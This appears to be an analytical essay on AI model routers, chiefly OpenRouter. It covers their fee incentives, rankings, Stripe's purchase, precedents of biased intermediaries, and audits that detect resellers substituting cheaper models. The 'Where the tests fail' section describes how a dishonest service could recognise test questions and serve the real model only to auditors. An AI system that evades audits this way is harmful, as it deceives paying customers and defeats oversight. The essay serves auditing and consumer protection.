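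OpenRouter tested the August router on five benchmarks covering knowledge, customer service, web search, research and code. At the default settings, running all five cost about $901, compared with $1,356 for the old router. Scores stayed about the same on three benchmarks and rose on two. A company trying to exploit a percentage fee would not have cut the cost of its own default by a third.

According to OpenRouter, the new router's default setting costs more per task than the previous generation's, so that the router can pick from a wider range of models. Customers who want to stay closer to the old costs can choose a low-cost setting. Plushcap's *OpenRouter Blog*, an index of the company's posts, dates the new router's introduction to 6 November.

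The fee would encourage a more expensive default, but the August tests suggest an innocent explanation. On questions about program code, the cheapest setting scored 30.4 per cent at a cost of $297, and the most expensive scored 60.7 per cent at $1,325. Customers who never change the settings may have been getting poor answers to hard questions. Whether the new default serves them depends on how much their answers have improved for the extra money, which the higher price alone doesn't show.

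### Rankings that can direct traffic

OpenRouter also influences people who choose their own models. It publishes rankings of the models its customers use, and Marks writes that developers came to treat these rankings as the main guide to which models are worth trying. Providers care about this audience too. Before releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI tested versions of it on OpenRouter under two aliases and used the feedback.

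People who have never used OpenRouter also see its rankings. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported that AI models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens between 5 and 11 October 2026. That figure came from OpenRouter, which handles only part of the world's AI traffic. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study by OpenRouter's investor Andreessen Horowitz based on OpenRouter data, reports that OpenAI's developer interface alone averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. Late the following month, OpenRouter was handling just over one trillion a day.

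The result also depends on whether the ranking counts tokens, which favours cheap models, or spending, which favours expensive ones. Open models account for 60 per cent of tokens but 26 per cent of spending, so OpenRouter could truthfully present either open or closed models as ahead.

A ranking can also reinforce itself, because developers try the models at the top, which helps keep them there. Under the August rule, the router sent requests straight to the leaders in spending, so a high rank brought traffic without any developer choosing the model. A provider with enough money could gain a place in the token rankings without paying OpenRouter anything, by giving its model away for a few weeks. Users might then take the model's popularity as a sign of quality.

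All this gives OpenRouter real influence over developers who shop around, but much less over companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenRouter is closest to being a gatekeeper for small laboratories that have few other ways to reach customers.

### Investors, a new owner and a "neutral layer"

In May 2026 OpenRouter (2026) announced that it had raised $113 million. CapitalG, an investment fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round. The venture arms of Nvidia, Databricks and Snowflake took part. Databricks and Snowflake also sell businesses access to AI models. Menlo Ventures, an existing investor in OpenRouter, also backs Anthropic.

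An investor with a small stake can't usually dictate how a router works, and it profits from OpenRouter's growth whichever models customers use. But an investor that also sells models, as Alphabet does, would gain far more from a small shift in traffic towards its own models than from its share of OpenRouter's fee. When a customer buys $100 of credit and spends it on Gemini, OpenRouter collects $5.50 and the company serving Gemini collects $100, before costs.

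The payments company Stripe agreed on 19 August to buy OpenRouter and completed the purchase on 10 November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe*, 2026). The site also reports that OpenRouter processed about 790 trillion tokens in October, 37 per cent more than in September.

Stripe did not disclose what it paid for OpenRouter. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites reports of $7.5 billion from the New York Times and more than $8 billion from Axios. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion in May, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Marks puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue in April at $50 million, so even the lower reported price is 150 times that. At that price, Stripe presumably expects either enormous growth or new ways to profit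 from OpenRouter's position.

Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said in Stripe's announcement that developers need a "neutral layer" to manage many models. In a post the same day, OpenRouter (2026) promised to keep every model on an equal footing and wrote that this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company".

A router can be neutral in the sense that it has no stake in which provider wins, or in the sense that it earns the same whatever it chooses. OpenRouter can reasonably claim the first kind of neutrality, since neither it nor Stripe competes with OpenAI or Google in making leading models. It lacks the second kind because its fee makes its earnings depend on what it chooses.

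Stripe's other business complicates even the first claim. Stripe says it already serves the vast majority of companies that develop or build with AI, and it earns money when their customers pay them. It now also owns a service that helps decide which of those companies get business. Stripe could, for example, offer a provider better placement in return for handling its payments, though OpenRouter has promised not to do this. The new host rule and the more expensive default both came before the purchase closed, so neither shows what Stripe will do as the owner.

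### How intermediaries profit from steering

Economists have studied several reasons for an intermediary to steer its users. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2011) considers an intermediary that knows which shop suits each visitor best and earns money from visits to shops. It may send a visitor to the wrong shop first. If she doesn't mind searching, she goes on to the right one, and the intermediary earns money from two visits instead of one. But people who dislike searching stop coming, so the intermediary has to weigh more income per visitor against fewer visitors. It can also benefit from diversion because diversion changes how the shops behave, for instance what prices they set.

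A router that charges a fee on every request faces a similar choice, because it earns more when a bad answer makes the user ask again. Suppose two models each cost $0.10 per answer, but only one can handle a certain type of question. The router earns 0.55 cents if it picks the right model first, and 1.1 cents if it picks the wrong one and the user retries. With these numbers, sending users to the wrong model first is profitable as long as the router loses fewer than half its customers. Mahmood's subscription provider had the opposite incentive, because it paid for each retry and could gain when users gave up.

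In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012), the sellers pay the adviser. The adviser, who might be a financial broker, also cares to some extent whether the customer gets a suitable product, because bad advice can damage a reputation or lead to a lawsuit. In a simple version, the adviser believes that product A is the suitable one with probability q and product B with probability 1 − q. Suitable advice is worth w to the adviser, who also receives f_A for selling A or f_B for selling B. Recommending A brings f_A + qw on average and recommending B brings f_B + (1 − q)w, so the adviser recommends A if

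q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B)/(2w).

An adviser who earns the same fee on two products recommends whichever is more likely to suit the customer. OpenRouter earns 0.495 cents more in fees when it picks the large model over the small one. If a good choice is worth 2 cents to OpenRouter in future business, it gains by picking the large model whenever the chance that this is the right choice exceeds 38 per cent. If a good choice is worth 10 cents, the threshold rises to 47.5 per cent, and the fee hardly distorts the decision.

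A payment from a provider could distort the router's choice far more. If A's provider secretly paid the router an extra 2 cents per answer and a good choice were worth only 2 cents to the router, the router would gain by picking A every time. OpenRouter writes in its FAQ that it often has partnerships with the labs that release models, but doesn't give the terms there. These partnerships may involve only early access, so they aren't evidence of commissions.

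Commissions can have benefits in Inderst and Ottaviani's analysis. A seller with low costs can afford to pay a larger commission, so commissions can lead customers to the product that is cheaper to supply. Requiring disclosure or capping commissions can therefore have unintended drawbacks.

*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) examines how sellers respond when an intermediary favours one of them. The effect on customers depends on whether their interests conflict with the seller's. They conflict over price, and bias hurts customers there because the favoured seller can charge more and still attract buyers. But sometimes a better product earns the seller more from each customer, for example because people use it more. The favoured seller then has a stronger reason than its rival to improve its product, and customers can end up better off than with an unbiased intermediary.

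A provider might profit from giving better answers to coding questions, since developers who get good results buy more of them. A drug maker profits from slanting its model's advice to doctors, because each unnecessary prescription earns the company money at the patient's expense. Suppose a router picks the drug maker's model unless a rival is better for the doctor by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drug maker can then give advice up to 0.05 worse than the best rival's and still keep the doctor as a user. Collina and colleagues' guarantee for users who choose one model assumes that the best offer wins. A router that favours one provider reduces the reward for making a better offer, so it can worsen the models' advice as well as the choice between them.

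### A hotel site that put more expensive offers first

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, shows what can happen when sellers pay an intermediary. It advertised itself in Australia as a way to find the cheapest hotel rate. Booking sites paid Trivago each time a user clicked on one of their offers, and Trivago displayed one offer per hotel more prominently than the others.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission took Trivago to court. In January 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Trivago had misled consumers, because its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid per click. Trivago's own data showed that in 66.8 per cent of listings, the most prominent offer was more expensive than another for the same hotel. In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. According to the Commission, consumers had overpaid by about A$38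 million, and Trivago had earned about A$58 million from clicks on offers that weren't the cheapest.

OpenRouter's published fees come from buyers rather than sellers, so the comparison applies fully only to a router that takes commissions. Steering by a router would also be harder to prove. A hotel room is the same whichever site sells it, so the court could compare prices directly. A router's operator can defend the choice of an expensive model by saying it is better, which will often be true. Prices are easier to compare when several hosts offer the same open model. The operator would have no such defence if the router regularly sent requests for Kimi to an expensive host that was no faster or more reliable than a cheaper one.

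If a model maker owned a leading router, the closer precedent would be the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

The evidence for suspicions about AI routers is much weaker than the evidence in either case. ChatGPT users' complaints about its router, Fusion's unexpected use of Claude Opus, and the higher cost of OpenRouter's new default do not establish that a router directed users to a model because that model was more profitable for the router's operator.

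### Rival routers and other ways to charge

A router that steers risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and OpenRouter has plenty of rivals. Marks lists LiteLLM, Portkey and Merge, which launched its own gateway in March 2026, as well as Amazon's cloud business. Ramp, a company that helps businesses control spending, launched a router on the day Stripe announced its purchase, according to Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026). (Contrary, which published Marks's profile, is an investor in Ramp.)

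Rivals that charge differently have different temptations. The table applies some invented fees to the models that cost $0.01 and $0.10.

| How the router earns money | Earned from the small model | Earned from the large model | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% of spending | $0.00055 | $0.0055 | Choose expensive models |
| 20% of the saving compared with the large model | $0.018 | Nothing | Choose cheap models |
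| $0.002 per request | $0.002 | $0.002 | Encourage more requests |
| $0.12 per answer, out of which it pays for the model | $0.11 | $0.02 | Choose cheap models |

Many router vendors advertise savings. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* lists one router advertised as saving 20 to 25 per cent and another as saving around 30 per cent. A company like Ramp could give its router away to attract customers for its other products, with the savings as the selling point. Such a company wouldn't gain from inflating the bill, but it would have a reason to choose models that are too weak, because customers would see the savings on every invoice and might not notice slightly worse answers.

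In *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026), GitHub told paying subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant that they would use 10 per cent less of their allowance per request if they let Copilot pick the model. At the time, the automatic setting was limited to models that used no more than one standard request each. The discount gives users some of the benefit of automatic selection, but it also suggests that GitHub values control over the choice of model.

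Other arrangements leave the intermediary less to gain. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers documentation* explains that the company charges nothing for passing on a request that uses the customer's own account with a provider. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* runs on a gateway controlled by the customer, who chooses the models for each level of difficulty and can test which one the router would pick for a sample question. That leaves little room for steering, but the customer has to run the software and know enough about the models to choose them.

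### What leaving costs, and who can leave

Switching away from OpenRouter is fairly easy. It uses the same technical format as OpenAI's developer interface, so a program written for one needs few changes to work with the other. OpenRouter refunds unused credit only within 24 hours of purchase and never refunds its 5.5 per cent fee, but customers don't have to hold a large balance. Leaving could become harder if Stripe combines routing with billing and financial records. Forrester points out that many companies struggle to compile a full record of their AI spending, and that Stripe is offering to do it for them.

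Being able to leave easily protects users only if they notice a problem. In the example with 100 questions, a router that moved ten of the 80 easy ones to the large model would raise the cost of the models from $2.80 to $3.70. Its fee would rise by about a third, so the router would earn more unless roughly a quarter of its customers left. A customer would see a higher bill but might assume the questions had been harder.

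The customers best able to check a router's choices also have the most reason to leave, because they can save on fees. A company that spends $1 million a month through OpenRouter pays $55,000 in fees, or $48,750 if it uses its own accounts with providers. For that money it could hire engineers to connect directly to a few providers. If the largest and most expert customers do this, those who remain will be less likely to check the router's choices. Reputation still gives them some protection, because one customer who reads the logs can warn everyone else, as happened with Fusion.

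A provider that dislikes how a router treats its models can also put pressure on the router, by refusing to supply them or by insisting that users open an account with the provider directly. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, a coding tool that offered several companies' models. Reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

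This leverage protects providers, and it helps users only when their interests match the providers'. A router would hesitate to steer customers away from Claude or GPT if the provider might withdraw the model in response. But Anthropic or OpenAI could use the same threat to ask for a better place in the default settings, while a small lab that depends on the router for customers could not. If a large provider did withdraw, the router's customers would also lose a model they could have used to check the others.

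## Can users check what a router did, and limit its power?

A router's customer sees an answer and a label that names a model. The label may be wrong because a reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one, or a host can run a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Even if every label is correct, a router can change how it chooses models without announcing it. Researchers can detect wrong labels fairly well, but finding out whether a router chose in the user's interest is much harder.

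### Testing which model answered

A single answer shows very little about which model produced it, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore sent the same prompts many times to a suspect service and to a reference copy of the model, and tested whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

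Their measure counts the positions at which two answers match. It adds the average count for two reference answers to the average count for two answers from the service, then subtracts twice the average count for one answer from each. If the reference and the service have the same distribution of answers, the result is zero on average.

Suppose the answer to a question is either "yes" or "no", and the reference copy returns "yes" 70 per cent of the time but the service only 50 per cent. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two answers from the service with probability 0.50, and one of each also with 0.50. The measure is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. With few answers, chance could produce such a gap. The tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a gap at least as large.

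In simulations with an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed and otherwise altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one model served by one host. Eleven differed from the Llama models that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. On one task, Perplexity's copy of a small Llama model differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed.

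### What later audits found

Unofficial resellers have a bad record. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the models' makers don't. At least 187 research papers had used these services. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting program, which recognises a model by its answers to selected questions. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official versions. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

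In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures in 24. But an endpoint can pass the test and still perform badly. The program recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 per cent through Google.

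Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial services that each sell many companies' models. Their classifier recognised 97 per cent of answers from the official GPT-5. At the nine services that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13 and 97 per cent of 275 answers. At three of those services, it recognised less than half. Two services charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied, one by 7.6 per cent and the other by 62.8 per cent.

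These rates don't describe the whole market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues left out OpenRouter because it discloses where it sends requests, and Lin and colleagues didn't name the services they tested.

Established hosts also differ in how well they serve the same open model. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The six compressed versions scored 9 points lower on a mathematics competition than the 13 full-precision ones. The compressed versions had names such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", so a customer who knew what these names meant could have avoided them.

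Many differences have honest causes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 himself and at first got broken requests to outside tools, although Moonshot's own service produced none. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites an experiment in which up to 3.2 per cent of a model's answers changed when a server handled 64 clients instead of one. *DiFR* (2025) reports an audit in which scores varied substantially among hosts of a small Llama model, either because of heavy compression or because of a harmless difference in how the hosts formatted prompts; the audit could not establish which.

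In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) wrote for OpenRouter that the company didn't believe any of its hosts had ever intentionally lowered quality. He described the hosts as long-term partners and said OpenRouter would share test results with them privately. OpenRouter has since published scores for each host. Moonshot has a stronger interest than OpenRouter in exposing bad copies of Kimi, because users may blame the model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* promises a public leaderboard of hosts' results.

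An endpoint that passes a test today may change next month. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They used the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which many services can return with an answer. Monitoring one endpoint this way would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test at the same frequency. But only 23 per cent of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach supplied these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the text of the answers and worked on 131 endpoints from 34 hosts.

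### Where the tests fail

Anyone with enough computing power can run the reference copy of an open model. For a closed model, the only reference is the maker's own service, so a comparison can expose a reseller that serves something else, but not a maker that quietly does so to everyone. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French state's site for comparing models, acknowledges that the site can't verify whether a closed model's answer comes from the model alone or also from hidden routing and processing.

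Partial substitution is harder to detect than complete substitution, and it can still pay. With the earlier prices of $0.01 and $0.10 per answer, a reseller that used the small model for 5 per cent of large-model requests would save $4,500 on every million answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for it by asking services to produce random numbers, since each model has its own habits when it imitates randomness. Suppose a fraction q of the substitute's answers have a feature that the real model's answers almost never have, and the service uses the substitute for a fraction ε of requests. To detect it with probability 1 − δ, the user needs about

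ln(1/δ) / (εq)

questions. If q is one half, 95 per cent certainty takes 20 questions when the service substitutes 30 per cent of the time, 120 at 5 per cent and 600 at 1 per cent. If the two models have no such distinguishing feature, the number grows with 1/ε², so a share ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many questions.

The researchers used 17 commercial models to simulate a service that replaced 30 per cent of one model's answers with another's. With 80 questions, they detected the substitution 85 per cent of the time and wrongly accused an honest service 1.7 per cent of the time. The detection rate covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that their method could tell apart well. Many of the remaining pairs were closely related models, which a dishonest service might well choose as substitutes.

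A service can also recognise when it is being tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could answer known benchmark questions with the real model and everything else with a cheaper one. A request for random digits is just as easy to spot. A careless auditor can also mistake an honest host's settings for model substitution, because according to *API-TAIL* (2026) such hosts usually choose settings such as the degree of randomness without documenting them.

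### Why a router's choice is harder to check

Which model answered is a factual question. To judge a router's choice, the user also has to know what the other models would have answered, how much better a different answer would have been, and whether the improvement was worth the price. Even a clearly wrong choice may be an honest mistake.

The rule can also change faster than anyone can test it. For requests that let a model use outside tools, OpenRouter re-ranks the available hosts about every five minutes by speed, success with tools and benchmark scores. According to OpenRouter's guide *Auto Exacto*, a host moves down the list if its benchmark score falls more than two standard deviations below a baseline for the model. Customers can look up the scores, which makes this rule unusually open.

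Cryptography could let a router prove that it followed its rule without publishing the rule. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the router first commits to a private list of sample questions and the models suited to them. After each request, it proves that it chose a model listed for similar questions, and the model's provider signs the answer so that the router can't replace it. The proofs add about four seconds to each answer, or a tenth of a second if the router chooses only once per conversation.

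The providers must take part and must not collude with the router. The proof also does not show whether the list is fair, since a router can prove that it followed a list that favours a partner's models. Yao and colleagues leave approval of the list to an independent auditor.

### An audit a user could run

A company that sends thousands of questions through a router can do without the router's cooperation:

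1. A small program selects a random share of the company's ordinary requests, before anyone knows which model the router will pick.
2. The router answers them as usual. The program sends copies directly to two or three other models, using the company's own accounts with their providers.
3. Someone who can't see which model wrote which answer grades them all.
4. The company compares the router's quality and price with what each of the other models would have delivered.

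The router can't detect this test because it receives only genuine requests. The comparison is also useful when the label is false, because it measures the answers the company actually got.

Comparing the router accurately with a rival model takes many questions. Suppose only one of the two gives a correct answer on a fifth of the questions. With a sample of 400, the measured difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,900 questions. Sending copies of these to the small and large models from the earlier example would cost $209, but grading at two minutes per question would take more than 60 hours. Models could do some of the grading, though a single judge may favour its own answers or long ones.

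Overspending is easier to find. In the earlier example, a fair router sent 20 of 100 questions to the large model and a self-interested one sent 30. In a sample of 400, the self-interested router would use the large model about 120 times instead of 80, and in about 40 of those 120 cases the graders would find the small model's answer just as good. An honest router that predicts badly could produce the same figures, so the company could also send the same questions to a rival router and check whether the mistakes consistently favour the models that earn the router the most.

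Passing a small audit is only weak evidence that a router will keep its commitments. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026) examined procedures that approve a router if it keeps its commitments on a sample of the data. When the procedure used 10 per cent of the data and required no safety margin, 23.6 per cent of cases ended with an approved router that then broke its commitments. Using 40 per cent of the data reduced this only to 17.6 per cent. Requiring a safety margin of 0.10 helped far more, reducing the rate to 4.0 per cent with the smaller sample and 0.4 per cent with the larger one.

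### Controls, and who sees the data

A user can also leave the router less to decide.

| Control | What it prevents | Main cost | Companies that see one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the model and the host | The router changing either one | No savings from routing | Router and host |
| Use one's own account with the provider | The router charging for one model and running another | Separate accounts and bills | Router and provider |
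| Run an open-source router | A hidden or self-interested rule | Staff time and skill | Host or provider |
| Keep logs | Nothing directly, but patterns become visible | Storing sensitive text safely | No additional company |
| Split requests between two routers | Dependence on one router | Two systems to maintain | One router and one host |

The simplest protection against steering is for the user to choose one model and host and stick to them. This doesn't stop the provider or host from altering the model, and it can be expensive. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, estimate from late-2025 data that routing among hosts made one Qwen model 37.8 per cent cheaper than buying it from its maker. They work for the company that runs the routing service they studied, and they didn't establish that the cheaper answers were equally good.

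Customers who use a router with their own provider accounts can check the providers' bills to see which models ran. If the router reports using Claude 1,000 times and Anthropic's bill shows 600, the customer knows something is wrong. But the router still chooses among the models, and it now holds a key that lets it spend the customer's money.

Open-source routing software protects the people who run it, but not their customers. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified, 11 had built their services on such software.

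A router's logs should name the host as well as the model. In *Same model, different provider, different structured output*, Costa describes spending several hours looking for a fault in his prompt before he found that one host of a Gemini model consistently left out certain information. But the router writes its own logs, so they are better evidence when the customer can compare them with a provider's bill.

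Splitting requests between two routers lets the user compare them and makes it easier to leave either one. But routers with the same kind of fee may still steer requests in the same direction, and each handles half as many, so auditing either one takes longer.

Most of these protections conflict to some degree with privacy. If a doctor asks one provider directly, one company sees her question. A router adds a second, and with the default Fusion panel, OpenRouter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all see it. Auditing with two more providers brings the total to six. Over many questions, a router that spreads requests among hosts may give parts of a patient's history to a dozen companies. OpenRouter works with more than 80 hosts and providers, and lets customers restrict which of them receive prompts. The doctor could audit with invented patients, but the test might not resemble her real questions,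 and a router could learn to recognise it.

### What the law requires

The EU has several rules on ranking, but legislators wrote them mainly for online shops, search results and social media. A 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users covers platforms through which businesses sell to consumers. These platforms must explain the main factors in their rankings and whether sellers can pay for a better place, but they don't have to publish their algorithms. The regulation probably doesn't cover most AI routing, because the customers are often businesses and buy from the router instead of dealing directly with the model's provider. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

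EU consumer law imposes a similar duty when consumers search among different sellers' products, and it forbids hiding paid placement in the results. These rules might cover a public catalogue of models. They less clearly cover an automatic router, because the consumer asks a question and receives an answer without seeing a ranked list.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain how they recommend content, but it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, which doesn't fit a private answer to one customer well. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own products above rivals'. One of the usual thresholds for being covered is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenRouter reports just over 10 million users worldwide.

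Laws against misleading customers cover more. Trivago lost its case in Australia under such a law, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices of any kind. A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and delivers GLM-4 has plainly deceived its customers, and a router that advertises neutrality while secretly taking commissions from providers probably has too. These laws do much less about a router that promises nothing about how it chooses. A hospital or large company can partly make up for this with a contract that requires the router to announce changes to its rule, disclose payments from providers and hand over complete logs. An individual user has to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere.
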